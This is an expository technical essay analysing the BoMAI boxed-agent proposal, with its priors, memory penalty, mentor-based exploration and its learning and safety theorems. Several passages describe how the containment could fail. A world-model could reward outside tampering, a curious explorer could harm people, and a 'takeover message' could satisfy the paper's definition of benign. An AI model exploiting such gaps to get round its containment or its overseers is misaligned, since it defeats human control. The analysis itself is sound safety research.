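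The designers therefore arranged for some of the guesses to fail. In the version that Cohen and colleagues published in May 2019, the operator left the room through an antechamber and, with a fixed probability, had to take a drug that would erase their memory of the episode. The world-models treated this random choice as one more action. A model like ν† had to guess the choice in advance, because the year it simulated would depend on whether the operator remembered the episode, and it had to rewind the simulation if the guess was wrong. The operator model could wait for the result and simulate only what followed.

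Let p be the probability of amnesia and θ the probability that ν† guesses amnesia. If an amnesia it failed to predict costs c₁ extra steps and a falsely predicted one costs c₂, the average waste per episode is

c₁ p (1 − θ) + c₂ (1 − p) θ.

This is linear in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range, and the waste is at least the smaller of c₁p and c₂(1 − p). If p = 0.5 and either mistake wastes 1,000 steps, ν† wastes 500 steps per episode for every value of θ. Its prior is then smaller by a factor of about β⁵⁰⁰.

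The draft that Cohen circulated earlier in 2019 combined this time penalty with a penalty on description length, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of the Turing machine. Paul Christiano won one of the larger prizes in the discussion for identifying a flaw in this combination. Suppose an honest simulation of the room takes 10¹⁵ steps per episode. If β is below 0.999, the time penalty reduces the simulation's prior by a factor of more than e^(10¹²).

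A rival could avoid nearly all of this. Its short program would run the same physics in advance, compute predictions for the first N episodes under every possible sequence of actions, and print a machine that stored them in a table. That machine would be fast, and the draft's prior did not penalise the time spent printing it. The rival needed only a few extra bits to specify N, because short programs can specify enormous numbers. Christiano calculated that the time penalty would have no effect until N exceeded the busy beaver number for 10¹², which is roughly the largest number that a program of a trillion bits can produce. The theorem held in the limit, but no real agent would ever have come near that many episodes.

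Cohen conceded the point, and the May version counted the machine's states instead of the length of its description. A machine that carries a large table in its rules needs many states, so the table lowers its prior. Cohen had already raised a difficulty with counting states in the same discussion. A universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program, needs few states and so gets a high prior. If it takes its program from the random bits on its noise tape, its predictions are an average over all programs, which planning with a single model was meant to avoid. The later penalty on memory at least counts against such a machine, because it has to store both the program it has read and that program's intermediate results.

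### What the earlier versions had to assume

Besides prior support, the May version needed three assumptions:

- **Useless Computation:** every time a memory-based model guesses wrongly about the amnesia, it wastes at least some fixed number of steps.
- **No Grue:** a model that applies noticeably different rules at different times, or to different sequences of actions, has a lower prior than a model that applies one of those rules throughout. The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which means green before a certain date and blue after it.
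- **Real-World Simulation:** if a model closely matches the true environment on-policy, the only short description of what it does there, in plain English, is that it simulates some feature of the real world.

The amnesia argument relied on the Useless Computation Assumption and covered only models that, like ν†, tie reward to later outside events. The other two assumptions ruled out stranger models, such as one that predicts correctly for every action BoMAI has taken so far and follows an unrelated rule for all other actions. Cohen and colleagues called their assumptions "very plausible but not ironclad".

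That seems generous, because a theorem about Turing machines is hard to check if it depends on which English sentences count as short. A footnote in the paper requires only that readers use the same definitions throughout. The Useless Computation Assumption is clearer but also open to doubt. In the forum discussion, David Krueger won a prize for a comment about reusing a simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events. A model that could do this might waste less computation than the assumption requires.

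In another footnote, Cohen and colleagues hoped that later research would find a way to do without the amnesia. The prior that Cohen announced in February 2020 needs neither the antechamber nor the Useless Computation and No Grue assumptions. The 2021 version does not use the Real-World Simulation Assumption either.

An assumption about memory, which Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption, replaces them. It is easier to state, and it refers to a quantity that designers could in principle measure. It also has to cover more than ν†. It applies even to models whose rewards correspond to nothing recognisable in the real world, so for it to hold, the strange models that No Grue used to exclude must also need extra memory. The intuition that a model needs extra memory to simulate the outside world does not obviously apply to them.

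### Comparison with speed priors

Cohen and colleagues present their prior as a successor to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior, which Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter improved in 2016. Both earlier priors penalise time, so a hypothesis is less probable if it takes longer to compute. Cohen explained in the forum discussion why he could not simply use one of them.

The problem is that the penalty keeps growing. Suppose a prior divides a program's weight by the number of steps it has run. A program that takes 1,000 steps per timestep has its weight divided by 1,000 after the first timestep and by a billion after the millionth. Over an endless history its weight shrinks to zero, even if it models the world perfectly. Cohen said an agent with such a prior can still predict surprisingly well if it averages over all its hypotheses. An agent that uses only its most probable hypothesis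 also predicts well, provided the truth has nonzero prior probability. As far as he could tell, an agent stops predicting well when it combines a speed prior with a single hypothesis, and BoMAI needs to use a single hypothesis.

BoMAI's priors avoid this by penalising each model according to its limit per episode. In the 2019 versions, a model limited to ℓ steps per episode received a penalty factor of β^ℓ once, however long it ran. The current prior applies the same factor to a model limited to ℓ cells of memory, which it can reuse in every episode. The true environment therefore keeps a fixed positive prior probability even if BoMAI runs forever.

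Counting memory instead of steps also makes chance simpler to handle. A machine that has only fair coin tosses can produce an event with a probability of exactly one third. It tosses twice, assigns three of the four results to three equally likely outcomes, and tosses again if it gets the fourth. No fixed number of tosses is always enough, so a strict limit on steps would exclude every model that contained such an event. The May version had to exempt steps in which the machine only read random bits. A limit on memory needs no exemption, because each new pair of tosses can reuse the same cells.

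Quantum physics is harder to accommodate. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* pointed out that ordinary computers seem to need exponentially many steps to simulate quantum systems, so a time penalty would give an accurate model of the room a very low prior probability. The commenter feared that faster hypotheses, including some that contained simulated agents, would rank above it for a very long time. Cohen answered that the theorems would still hold because the number of steps is finite, but agreed that the delay was bad.

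A memory penalty does not count those steps, but simulating a quantum system directly also takes a lot of memory. Writing down the state of n two-level particles takes up to 2ⁿ numbers, or about a quadrillion for 50 particles. The theorems require only that the model of the room fit into some finite number of cells. The amount of evidence BoMAI needs before it adopts that model depends on the number of cells.

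## Exploring by handing control to a human mentor

When the memory penalty is severe, BoMAI plans with crude models until it has enough evidence to replace them. In the fourth step of the construction, BoMAI explores by handing control to a human mentor, which gives it evidence it might never get from its own choices.

### Why BoMAI has to explore

An agent that always takes the action it currently thinks best can stay wrong forever. For example, BoMAI's most probable model might predict a total reward of 3 for an episode if BoMAI explains its answers with examples, and 6 if it doesn't, when the operator would actually give 9 for the examples. BoMAI then never writes any, so nothing it observes corrects the model.

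Planning with the full range of hypotheses does not solve this. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown timestep and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a prior probability of one half to this change never coming. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per timestep and scaled so that a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at timestep 100 and gets 0, the probability that the change never comes rises to 102/103, and the expected value of another attempt is at most about 0.455. The agent then does better to give up, even though the change might come at the next timestep.

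### Why it should not explore by itself

Designers could make an agent keep exploring, but in the same paper Cohen and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still available from its current position.

For any computable plan, such as cutting the power cable, and any number n, some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the agent has carried out the plan n times, and then gives the maximum reward forever. An agent that stopped after n − 1 attempts would miss this reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep carrying out every computable plan for as long as the opportunity recurs. The proof assumes that the agent cannot earn nearly maximal reward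 forever in the real environment.

If a plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, and it falls towards zero with further attempts. The agent can avoid this only by losing the ability to cause its own destruction, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. The theorem holds for any event, including harm to people.

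The theorem does not cover BoMAI directly, because it concerns agents that try to perform optimally in environments that never restart. But an agent that explored out of curiosity inside the room would have a similar problem. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen says such an agent would have to "try killing everyone just to check" whether that earned a high reward. The walls would stop it from acting directly, but if it tried all possible messages, some would lead the operator to do harm after leaving.

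One commenter thought direct exploration would be safe as long as manipulating the operator remained the easiest route to full reward. Cohen disagreed, saying that an agent that picks its own exploratory policies will try every computable one until it dies. Cohen's argument is better because an exploring agent chooses actions for what it might learn, while the commenter's point applies to an agent that chooses them for their reward.

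Occasional random actions would not teach BoMAI enough either. Suppose an agent explores at timestep t with probability 1/t, and some feature of its environment is visible only at timesteps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On average, the agent would explore at those timesteps only once in total, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

### What the mentor does

BoMAI therefore leaves exploration to a human mentor. In an exploratory episode, the mentor chooses every action by writing the text that appears on the screen. The operator replies and gives rewards as usual, and BoMAI learns from the result. The mentor has to be shut in as well, because messages from a mentor outside would have to pass through the walls and break the seal.

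The theorems hold even if the mentor is not good at the task, but we need a mentor we trust not to cause whatever we fear from reckless exploration. In the paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

Alternatively, the agent could explore while a person vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues agree that this is better if the person can recognise every risky action, since it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. They prefer a mentor because some dangerous sequences of actions are long and unfamiliar. A person would be unlikely to carry out such a sequence, but might fail to recognise it when the agent did.

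The mentor plays whole episodes because BoMAI has to learn what happens when the mentor acts for an entire episode. If the mentor took over each timestep independently with probability 0.1, the mentor would play every step of a ten-timestep episode only once in ten billion episodes, on average.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an earlier agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which has no episodes. It therefore considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length and decides at each timestep whether to continue. If it committed to long expeditions, its expected reward would keep collapsing. BoMAI needs only one length of exploration because its objective covers exactly one episode.

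### Measuring what an episode would teach

BoMAI borrows the inquisitive agent's idea of exploring more when there is more to learn. It has beliefs about both the true environment and the mentor's policy. Each pair of a world-model ν and a mentor policy π has probability w(ν, π), the product of their individual probabilities. BoMAI updates its beliefs about the environment after every episode, but updates its beliefs about the mentor's policy only after episodes the mentor plays.

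The information gained from an episode measures how far these probabilities move:

gain = Σ w(ν, π | after) × log₂[ w(ν, π | after) / w(ν, π | before) ], summed over all pairs.

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones, and with base-2 logarithms its unit is the bit. It is zero if the beliefs stay the same and positive otherwise. BoMAI cannot know the gain in advance, so before each episode it calculates the expected gain, IG, by averaging over everything it thinks might happen if the mentor played. It then hands control to the mentor with probability

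p = min(1, η × IG).

The designers choose the positive constant η. A larger η makes BoMAI call the mentor more readily.

Suppose the mentor's policy is already known and an episode can only succeed or fail. Model A predicts success with probability 0.9, model B with probability 0.1, and both are equally likely. A success raises A to 0.9 and lowers B to 0.1, so the gain is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

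A failure swaps the two models' probabilities and gives the same gain, so the expected gain is also about 0.53 bits. With η = 0.5, BoMAI calls the mentor with probability about 0.27. The table shows how these values change as BoMAI becomes more confident in A.

| Probability of A before | After a success | After a failure | Expected gain (bits) | Probability of calling the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
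| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.917 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.9991 | 0.00025 | 0.00013 |

In the paper on the inquisitive agent, Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected gain equals the average divergence of each model's predictions from those of the whole mixture. The gain is therefore large when plausible models make different predictions. If they all predict the same thing, the expected gain is zero, even if BoMAI doesn't know which of them is true.

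The gain does not depend on whether the information is useful. BoMAI may call the mentor even when it would learn only one of the mentor's mannerisms, because that also changes its beliefs about the mentor's policy.

### Why exploration fades

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove four theorems about how well BoMAI learns. All four assume prior support, meaning that the prior gives nonzero probability to both the true environment μ and the mentor's true policy. Whether a computable system could meet this assumption is a separate question. The theorems also require the prior to have finite entropy, a measure of how much there is to learn in total. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/w) over all pairs of environment and mentor policy, weighted by w, the pair's prior probability.

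A prior over infinitely many hypotheses can have infinite entropy if its weights shrink too slowly, but the memory penalty prevents this. With β = 0.5, the machines with S states together get a weight proportional to 1/S³. Identifying one of them takes a number of bits roughly proportional to S, so their contribution to the entropy falls like 1/S², and the sum over all S is finite.

Theorem 1, called Limited Exploration, states that the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite. Cohen and colleagues prove it as follows:

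1. Before an episode, BoMAI expects to gain at least p × IG bits, because the mentor plays with probability p and the expected gain is never negative when BoMAI plays.
2. By definition p is at most η × IG, so IG is at least p/η. The expected gain from the episode is therefore at least p²/η.
3. Over BoMAI's whole life, the expected gains add up to no more than the prior's entropy, Ent(w). For any pair, the logarithms of successive changes in its probability add up to the logarithm of its latest probability divided by its prior. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this total is at most log₂(1/w). Averaging over all pairs gives the entropy.
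4. It follows that the expected sum of p² is at most η × Ent(w), if we calculate the expectation from BoMAI's own prior beliefs.
5. Those beliefs are an average over many possible worlds, and the real one has a weight of w(πʰ) × w(μ), where πʰ is the mentor's policy. Since p² is never negative, the real world's share cannot exceed the whole average, so dividing by this weight gives a bound for the real world.

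The result is

E[Σ p²] ≤ η × Ent(w) / (w(πʰ) × w(μ)).

If η = 1, the entropy is 20 bits and both weights are 2⁻¹⁰, the bound is 20 × 2²⁰, or about 21 million. The mentor could therefore play all of the first 21 million or so episodes without exceeding the bound. At an hour each, those episodes would take about 2,400 years.

A weight of 2⁻¹⁰ is also much higher than a model of the real world would get. In the earlier example, the operator model ν* needed 30 more cells than the crude model. If ν* is the true environment and β = 0.01, its prior weight is at most 10⁻⁶⁰ when the rest of the prior treats the two models alike. Dividing by that weight multiplies the bound by at least 10⁶⁰. A more severe penalty, which the safety theorem requires, therefore weakens this bound.

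The bound may greatly overstate the amount of exploration. In the same example, ν* overtook the crude model after only about 200 timesteps. The division in step 5 allows for the worst case, where BoMAI explores heavily in the real world and hardly at all in the other worlds it considered possible. The theorem proves that the sum is finite, but the bound is useless for predicting how large the sum will be.

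### How often BoMAI calls the mentor

BoMAI could keep calling the mentor forever even if the sum of squares is finite. If p were 1/i in episode i, the squares would add up to about 1.64, but the probabilities themselves would have an infinite sum. BoMAI would call the mentor in about 14 of the first million episodes and about 21 of the first billion. Cohen, Catt and Hutter note about the inquisitive agent that exploring with probability 1/t still means exploring infinitely often.

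Something similar happens in the example with models A and B if only the mentor's episodes can distinguish them. BoMAI's beliefs do not change between those episodes, so p stays at the same positive value and BoMAI is always certain to call the mentor again eventually. The waits tend to grow, averaging about 4 episodes when the models are equally likely, 80 when A has probability 0.99 and 7,900 when it has probability 0.9999.

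We can still put an upper limit on the mentor's expected share of episodes. If C is the bound on the expected sum of squares, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number of mentor episodes among the first N is at most √(C × N). The mentor's expected share is therefore at most √(C/N), which shrinks towards zero as N grows. If C is 21 million, this limit falls below 1 per cent only after about 210 billion episodes.

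Cohen and colleagues also say that the exploration probability, p, declines "essentially" faster than 1/√i. In the conference version, they claim this for p itself, with probability 1, while in the journal version they claim it for p's expected value. Neither claim follows strictly from a finite sum of squares, because p could still spike. For example, if p is 1/k in episode 2ᵏ and zero in all other episodes, the squares have a finite sum, but p is 0.05 in episode 2²⁰ (1,048,576), about 50 times 1/√i. Spikes may even be desirable, since BoMAI should ask for help when it meets something new.

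The decline matters because the mentor is already a general intelligence, and BoMAI would be of little use if it needed one for every episode. Cohen and colleagues suggest that many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor, or that the designers could dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied with BoMAI's performance. Without the mentor, further improvement is no longer guaranteed.

### Predicting both policies accurately

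Theorems 2 and 3 concern the world-model with which BoMAI plans. Theorem 2 states that, with probability 1, this model's predictions about an episode played by the mentor approach the true probabilities. The proof shows that a lasting error would keep exploration going:

1. Suppose the model's probability for some possible episode is wrong by at least ε.
2. BoMAI must then consider that episode possible. Its mixture gives the episode a probability of at least z × ε, where z is the lowest probability that the true pair ever has. Cohen and colleagues prove that z is above zero with probability 1.
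3. If the episode happened, it would noticeably shift the odds between the true environment and the model BoMAI is using, because they disagree about its probability. BoMAI would learn something.
4. The expected gain therefore cannot fall below a positive number that depends on ε and z, and neither can p.
5. By Theorem 1, p approaches zero, so an error of this size can occur in only finitely many episodes.

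The minimum in step 4 can be extremely small, so a low exploration rate does not show that BoMAI's model is accurate. The proof gives an expected gain of at least ½ × z³ × ε × (1 − √(1 − ε))², measured with natural logarithms. If z = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The proof therefore allows BoMAI, at η = 1, to call the mentor less than once in a billion episodes while its model is still wrong by a tenth about some episode. BoMAI also cannot work out how accurate it is from its expected gain, because z depends on what the truth is.

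Theorem 3 makes the same claim about episodes that BoMAI plays itself. The proof relies on a 2009 result by Hutter that if the truth has nonzero prior probability, the predictions of the most probable hypothesis approach the true probabilities for the sequence the agent observes. BoMAI's sequence mixes its own episodes with the mentor's, but eventually p stays below one half. From then on, any error about its own play causes an error at least half as large in the predictions for the mixture. Since the error for the mixture approaches zero, so does the error about BoMAI's own play.

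In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen considered reserving a fixed number of opening episodes for the mentor. This would give BoMAI a good start but could not replace the experience that Theorem 3 depends on, because a model can predict the mentor's episodes well and still be wrong about what happens when BoMAI follows its own plans.

### What "human-level" means

By Theorem 4 (Human-Level Intelligence), with probability 1, BoMAI's expected reward for an episode eventually stays above the mentor's or falls short by no more than any positive margin we choose. For example, it falls short by more than 0.01 in only finitely many episodes.

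The proof combines the two results about prediction. Suppose BoMAI's predictions of total reward are accurate to within 0.1, and the mentor would earn 7. BoMAI's model then predicts at least 6.9 for the mentor's policy. BoMAI chose its own policy because no other has a higher predicted reward, so the model predicts at least 6.9 for that policy too, and its real expected reward is at least 6.8. As the prediction errors approach zero, so does the possible shortfall of 0.2. The few episodes the mentor still controls don't add to the shortfall, because the mentor earns its own usual reward in them.

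BoMAI needs both kinds of accuracy. If it underestimated the mentor's approach, as in the earlier case of answers that include examples, it could choose a worse one. If it overestimated its own plan, it could choose that plan and get less reward than it predicted. The theorems do not guarantee accuracy about any third policy, so BoMAI may never discover an excellent approach that neither it nor the mentor takes. For the same reason, they do not rule out the memory model ν†, so the safety theorem needs a separate argument.

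Cohen and colleagues call the result "human-level" because it holds for any task. But "human-level" means the level of this particular mentor, measured only by the operator's reward. If the mentor earns 2 out of a possible 10, the theorem guarantees about 2. A better mentor raises the guarantee but doesn't make the operator reward the right things.

The comparison also starts from the current history, so the mentor's expected reward in episode i is what the mentor would earn by taking over after everything BoMAI has already done. If earlier episodes had left the operator confused or hostile, the mentor would face the same disadvantage. BoMAI could then match the mentor even though both would have done better if the mentor had been in control from the beginning.

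The formal model also treats the mentor's policy as a function of the history, so it assumes the mentor has no relevant information that is missing from BoMAI's history. The proofs therefore do not cover a case where the mentor and the operator have both read the morning's news and BoMAI has not. If the mentor brings up a topic from the news and the operator is pleased, BoMAI could conclude that the topic itself earns reward, and then raise it on a day when nobody cares about it.

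### The claim of superhuman performance

The theorem sets a minimum for BoMAI's performance, but Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better. They argue that people learn only a small part of what their observations could teach them, while BoMAI would draw every inference the evidence supports. Given enough data about cancer, they suggest, it could propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor was not particularly good at the subject. They call this speculation, and Cohen says of it in the forum discussion, "I know I don't prove it".

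A commenter there questioned whether this would be impressive for the amount of computation involved. The number of action sequences BoMAI searches when planning grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With two possible actions per timestep and 30 timesteps, there are about a billion sequences. The commenter would bet on a billion humans instead, since they could do the same search by brute force and would probably find something smarter to do. Cohen replied that a practical version would replace the exhaustive search with one that needs less computation, and that rough models of people would be enough to surpass human performance. Neither offered a calculation or an experiment.

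Some evidence suggests that an agent can surpass the person or program that guides it. The paper on curiosity introduces an agent called Mentee, which, like BoMAI, defers to a mentor when it expects to learn enough, but which plans beyond a single episode. In a small simulated environment where some mistakes were irreversible, Cohen and colleagues found that an approximation of Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and several agents that explored by themselves. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter also point to the first expert-level programs for Go and StarCraft, which learned partly from human play. Those programs improved further by playing huge numbers of games against themselves, where the worst result of a bad experiment was a lost game. BoMAI cannot practice this way, so the programs' success is weak evidence about how far it would surpass its mentor.

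## Proving that the agent becomes unambitious

The learning theorems show that BoMAI's world-model becomes accurate about what happens when BoMAI or the mentor acts, but the memory model ν† can predict this just as accurately as the operator model ν*. The last step is to prove that BoMAI eventually stops planning with models like ν†. Cohen and colleagues define the models they want to exclude, prove that a severe enough memory penalty excludes every model larger than the true environment's model, and assume that the dangerous models are all larger.

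### Matching a model's rewards to the world

Roughly, a model is safe if its rewards do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions caused. Cohen and colleagues point out that this makes no sense as stated, because a model's reward is a number in a calculation and real-world events cannot cause it. They therefore match those numbers to something real and examine its causes.

The proof begins with a real-world feature, a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the world. The function may be partial, leaving some states without a value. One example is the reward the computer has given BoMAI since its last action, which has no value while the operator is still reading. A feature is properly timed if it has a value at least once between any two consecutive actions, whatever BoMAI does. The feature's value for a timestep is the first value it takes after that timestep's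 action.

A world-model models a properly timed feature if, for every sequence of actions, the model's reward at each timestep has the same probability distribution as the feature. For example, if the operator would give a certain joke a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, a model of the operator's rewards must output 1 after that joke with the same probability, even if BoMAI never tells the joke.

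A world-model is benign if it models a feature whose value in episode i does not depend on outside events caused by the actions of episode i.

| Feature | Properly timed? | Depends on outside effects of the same episode? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward the computer has given BoMAI since its last action | Yes | No |
| The latest reward in the computer's memory just before BoMAI acts again | Yes | Yes, at the last timestep |
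| The operator's mood on leaving the room | No, it has one value per episode | Not applicable |

The second feature is harmless for most of the episode because the door is shut between one action and the next. After the last action, though, the operator leaves and someone starts a new episode before BoMAI acts again. Somebody could change the stored number during that gap, so a model of this feature is not benign.

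The memory model ν† uses the number stored a year later, usually long after BoMAI's next action. That number is not a properly timed feature, so ν† is not benign unless its rewards happen to match another feature that is properly timed.

Cohen and colleagues say that maximising reward within a model amounts to maximising the modelled feature in the real world. Strictly, this follows only for actions fixed in advance. For example, an operator might type a random digit, 0 or 1, and give a reward of 1 if BoMAI repeats it. Any fixed answer earns the reward half the time. A model that decides the reward by an unrelated coin toss therefore has the same reward distribution as the real world for every fixed sequence of actions, but in that model BoMAI gains nothing by repeating the digit. A stricter definition would have to match the joint distribution of observations and rewards.

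In their definitions, Cohen and colleagues also do not try to settle what a state of the real world is. They call making proper timing mathematically precise an "enormous" project, and argue that it only needs to be possible in principle.

### How much counts as benign

The definition allows far more than it seems to, because any function of the world's state can be a feature. Cohen and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from their wording.

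The state of the world includes the computer's record of BoMAI's actions. Suppose that in one version of the memory model, a takeover message at the last timestep makes the final reward 1, and any other text leaves it at 0.7. Let G be a feature that is 1 if the record contains that message and 0.7 if it doesn't. G has a value as soon as BoMAI acts, while the door is still shut, so nothing outside can affect it. The model's final reward matches G whatever BoMAI writes, and we can define G for the other timesteps in the same way. The model therefore literally meets the definition of benign, but BoMAI would send the takeover message if it planned with this model.

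The same trick works if the takeover might fail. G can then also depend on something random in the room, such as the position of a dust particle, with odds that match the model's. Since we can construct such a feature for almost any model, almost every model would count as benign, and a proof that BoMAI ends up with a benign one would offer no protection.

Cohen and colleagues evidently mean something narrower, because they say that a model may fail to be benign by not modelling "anything recognizable at all". If only recognisable features count, such as the number the operator enters, G is excluded. But someone then has to specify which features are recognisable. The Real-World Simulation Assumption in the May 2019 version had a similar problem, since it depended on short descriptions in plain English.

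The narrower reading is also too strict, because it requires a model to match its feature exactly. A model could be right about everything BoMAI does, but assign a probability of 1.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent to a typing slip after a message BoMAI never sends. The error is harmless, but the model matches no recognisable feature, so it is not benign under this reading. A better definition would restrict the features and tolerate small errors.

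The proof works on either reading, because it needs only two groups of models and an assumption about how much memory one group uses. But the safety of the resulting agent depends on the narrower reading.

### Accuracy over the whole future

The proof also needs a measure of how accurate a model is. The total variation distance between two sets of predictions, P and Q, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

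d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

A world-model is ε-accurate on-policy after episode i if its distance from the true environment is at most ε, given the history so far and BoMAI's actual policy. This standard is strict because the distance accounts for events across BoMAI's entire future.

Suppose that at each timestep the operator independently gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.70, and a model puts that probability at 0.71. The distance is 0.01 for a single reward, about 0.27 for the next thousand rewards taken together, and over 0.999 for the next hundred thousand, since one could almost certainly tell from the share of 1s which probability was right. Over an endless future the distance is 1, the largest possible. A model can therefore be ε-accurate for a small ε only if its errors nearly vanish on the path BoMAI actually follows. It can still be wrong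 about everything BoMAI never does, so ν† has a distance of 0 if nobody ever tampers with the memory.

*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) proves that the most probable model eventually meets this standard. With probability 1, the model's distance from the truth approaches zero if the set of models is countable (we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on) and includes the truth. BoMAI's set is countable because each model consists of a Turing machine with a finite table of rules and a limit on its memory.

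The proof takes the ratio of the history's probability under each model to its probability under the true environment. With probability 1, this ratio converges. If the limit is zero, the model's posterior probability eventually falls below that of the true environment and stays there. If the limit is positive, the model's predictions about the whole future merge with the true ones, by an extension of a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. In both cases, BoMAI cannot keep using a model that stays inaccurate.

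However, BoMAI may never settle on one model. Hutter describes two models whose predictions grow ever closer while their posterior probabilities keep overtaking each other. The safety theorem must therefore cover every model BoMAI uses after some point.

### Excluding the models that are larger than the truth

Lemma 1 in the conference version (Lemma 4 in the journal version) establishes the effect of the memory penalty. As β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually plans only with models that use no more space than μ, the true environment's model. If several programs are perfectly accurate for all actions, μ can be any of them, so we may take the one that uses the least space.

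Cohen and colleagues prove it as follows:

1. Divide the world-models into those that use at most as much space as μ and those that use more.
2. Merge all the larger models into one rival, ρ. Its predictions are the average of theirs, weighted by prior probability, and its prior weight W is their total. If any larger model is more probable than μ, then ρ is too, so it is enough to keep ρ behind μ.
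3. Divide the probability ρ gave to the history by the probability μ gave to it. This likelihood ratio starts at 1, and its expected value never rises above 1, because μ is true.
4. The ratio settles towards a limit with probability 1, and the expected value of that limit is also at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can be as large as c with a probability of at most 1/c. The probability that the ratio is c or more infinitely often is therefore at most 1/c, as Hutter proved.
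5. The rival overtakes μ only if the ratio reaches w(μ)/W, where w(μ) is the prior weight of μ. Setting c to this value shows that BoMAI plans with larger models infinitely often with a probability of at most W/w(μ).
6. Every larger model has a higher power of β in its prior than μ does. As β approaches zero, W therefore shrinks faster than w(μ), and the bound approaches zero.

We can check step 3 with a single reward. If μ assigns probability 0.7 to a reward of 1 and ρ assigns it 0.5, then a reward of 1 multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.7 and a reward of 0 multiplies it by 0.5/0.3. The expected factor is 0.7 × 0.5/0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5/0.3 = 1. Chance can raise the ratio in favor of a false rival ρ for a while, but the ratio doesn't rise on average.

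The merging in step 2 lets the argument cover infinitely many models. If we applied the 1/c limit to each larger model separately, we would have to add up infinitely many chances of failure.

The bound has to hold for every policy, because changing β changes which models BoMAI plans with, and therefore what it does and observes. The policy's probabilities appear in both the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio and cancel, so the bound doesn't depend on the policy.

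Ville's inequality, which the paper does not use, strengthens the lemma. It gives the same upper bound of 1/c on the probability that the ratio ever reaches c. If β is small enough for the lemma, BoMAI will therefore probably never plan with a model larger than μ, from the first episode onwards. The remaining wait is until the smaller models either become accurate or are no longer used for planning.

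### How small β has to be

Cohen and colleagues do not work out a value for β, but we can for the simpler prior in the conference version, which does not specify how the weight depends on the machine. Suppose we give machine k a weight p(k), with the weights summing to 1, and divide each machine's weight among the possible numbers of cells ℓ in proportion to β^ℓ. The prior of machine k with ℓ cells is then p(k) × (1 − β) × β^ℓ.

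Let p be the weight of the machine that computes the true environment, and let ℓ be the number of cells it needs. Then

w(μ) = p(1 − β)β^ℓ and W = β^(ℓ+1),

so the chance of failure is at most

W/w(μ) = β/(p(1 − β)).

The size of the true model cancels out. If p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and we want at most a 1 per cent chance of failure, β must be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁷.

At that value, if two machines have equal weight, a model that uses one more cell than the other must have given the history about 2¹⁰⁰⁷ times the probability to make up for it, which is an advantage of about 1,007 bits. In the earlier example, ν* needed 30 more cells than the crude model and gained one bit on it per timestep. It caught up after about 200 timesteps at β = 0.01, but would need about 30,000 at β = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁷. If an accurate model of the room needed a trillion more cells than a crude one and gained 1,000 bits per timestep, catching up would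 take about a trillion timesteps, or 1.9 million years at one timestep a minute.

Nobody knows p, and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is only an illustration. If p were 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, the penalty per cell would rise to about a million bits. Designers therefore cannot tell whether their β is small enough. If β is too large, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. BoMAI might still behave well in that case, because the bound allows for the worst case. If β is smaller than necessary, BoMAI only learns more slowly, so a tiny β is the safer choice.

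The prior in the journal version needs an even smaller β because it also counts the machine's states as space. Suppose the true model's machine has 1,000 states. A rival with the same tape and 1,001 states is larger by log₂(1.001), or about 0.0014 of a cell. For this difference to reduce the rival's prior by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁷, β would have to be about 2⁻⁶⁹⁸⁰⁰⁰. The limit in Lemma 1 still exists, since every BoMAI model larger than μ is larger by at least some fixed amount, but the required β is even less practical.

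### The assumption and the theorem

Lemma 1 would not help if a dangerous model could be as small as μ. The Space Requirements Assumption excludes this by stating that for every sufficiently small ε, with probability 1, any non-benign world-model that is ε-accurate on-policy after some episode uses more space than μ.

Like ν†, a model that ties reward to the outside effects of an episode should need memory for the outside world as well as for the room. The assumption requires only that the dangerous model be even slightly larger, because a small enough β can turn any difference in size into a large difference in probability. If ν† needed exactly as many cells as ν*, the assumption would fail, and no value of β would favour ν*. The strict standard of accuracy makes the assumption easier to satisfy, since the assumption then doesn't cover models whose on-policy errors persist. The theorem relies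 on the assumption without proving it.

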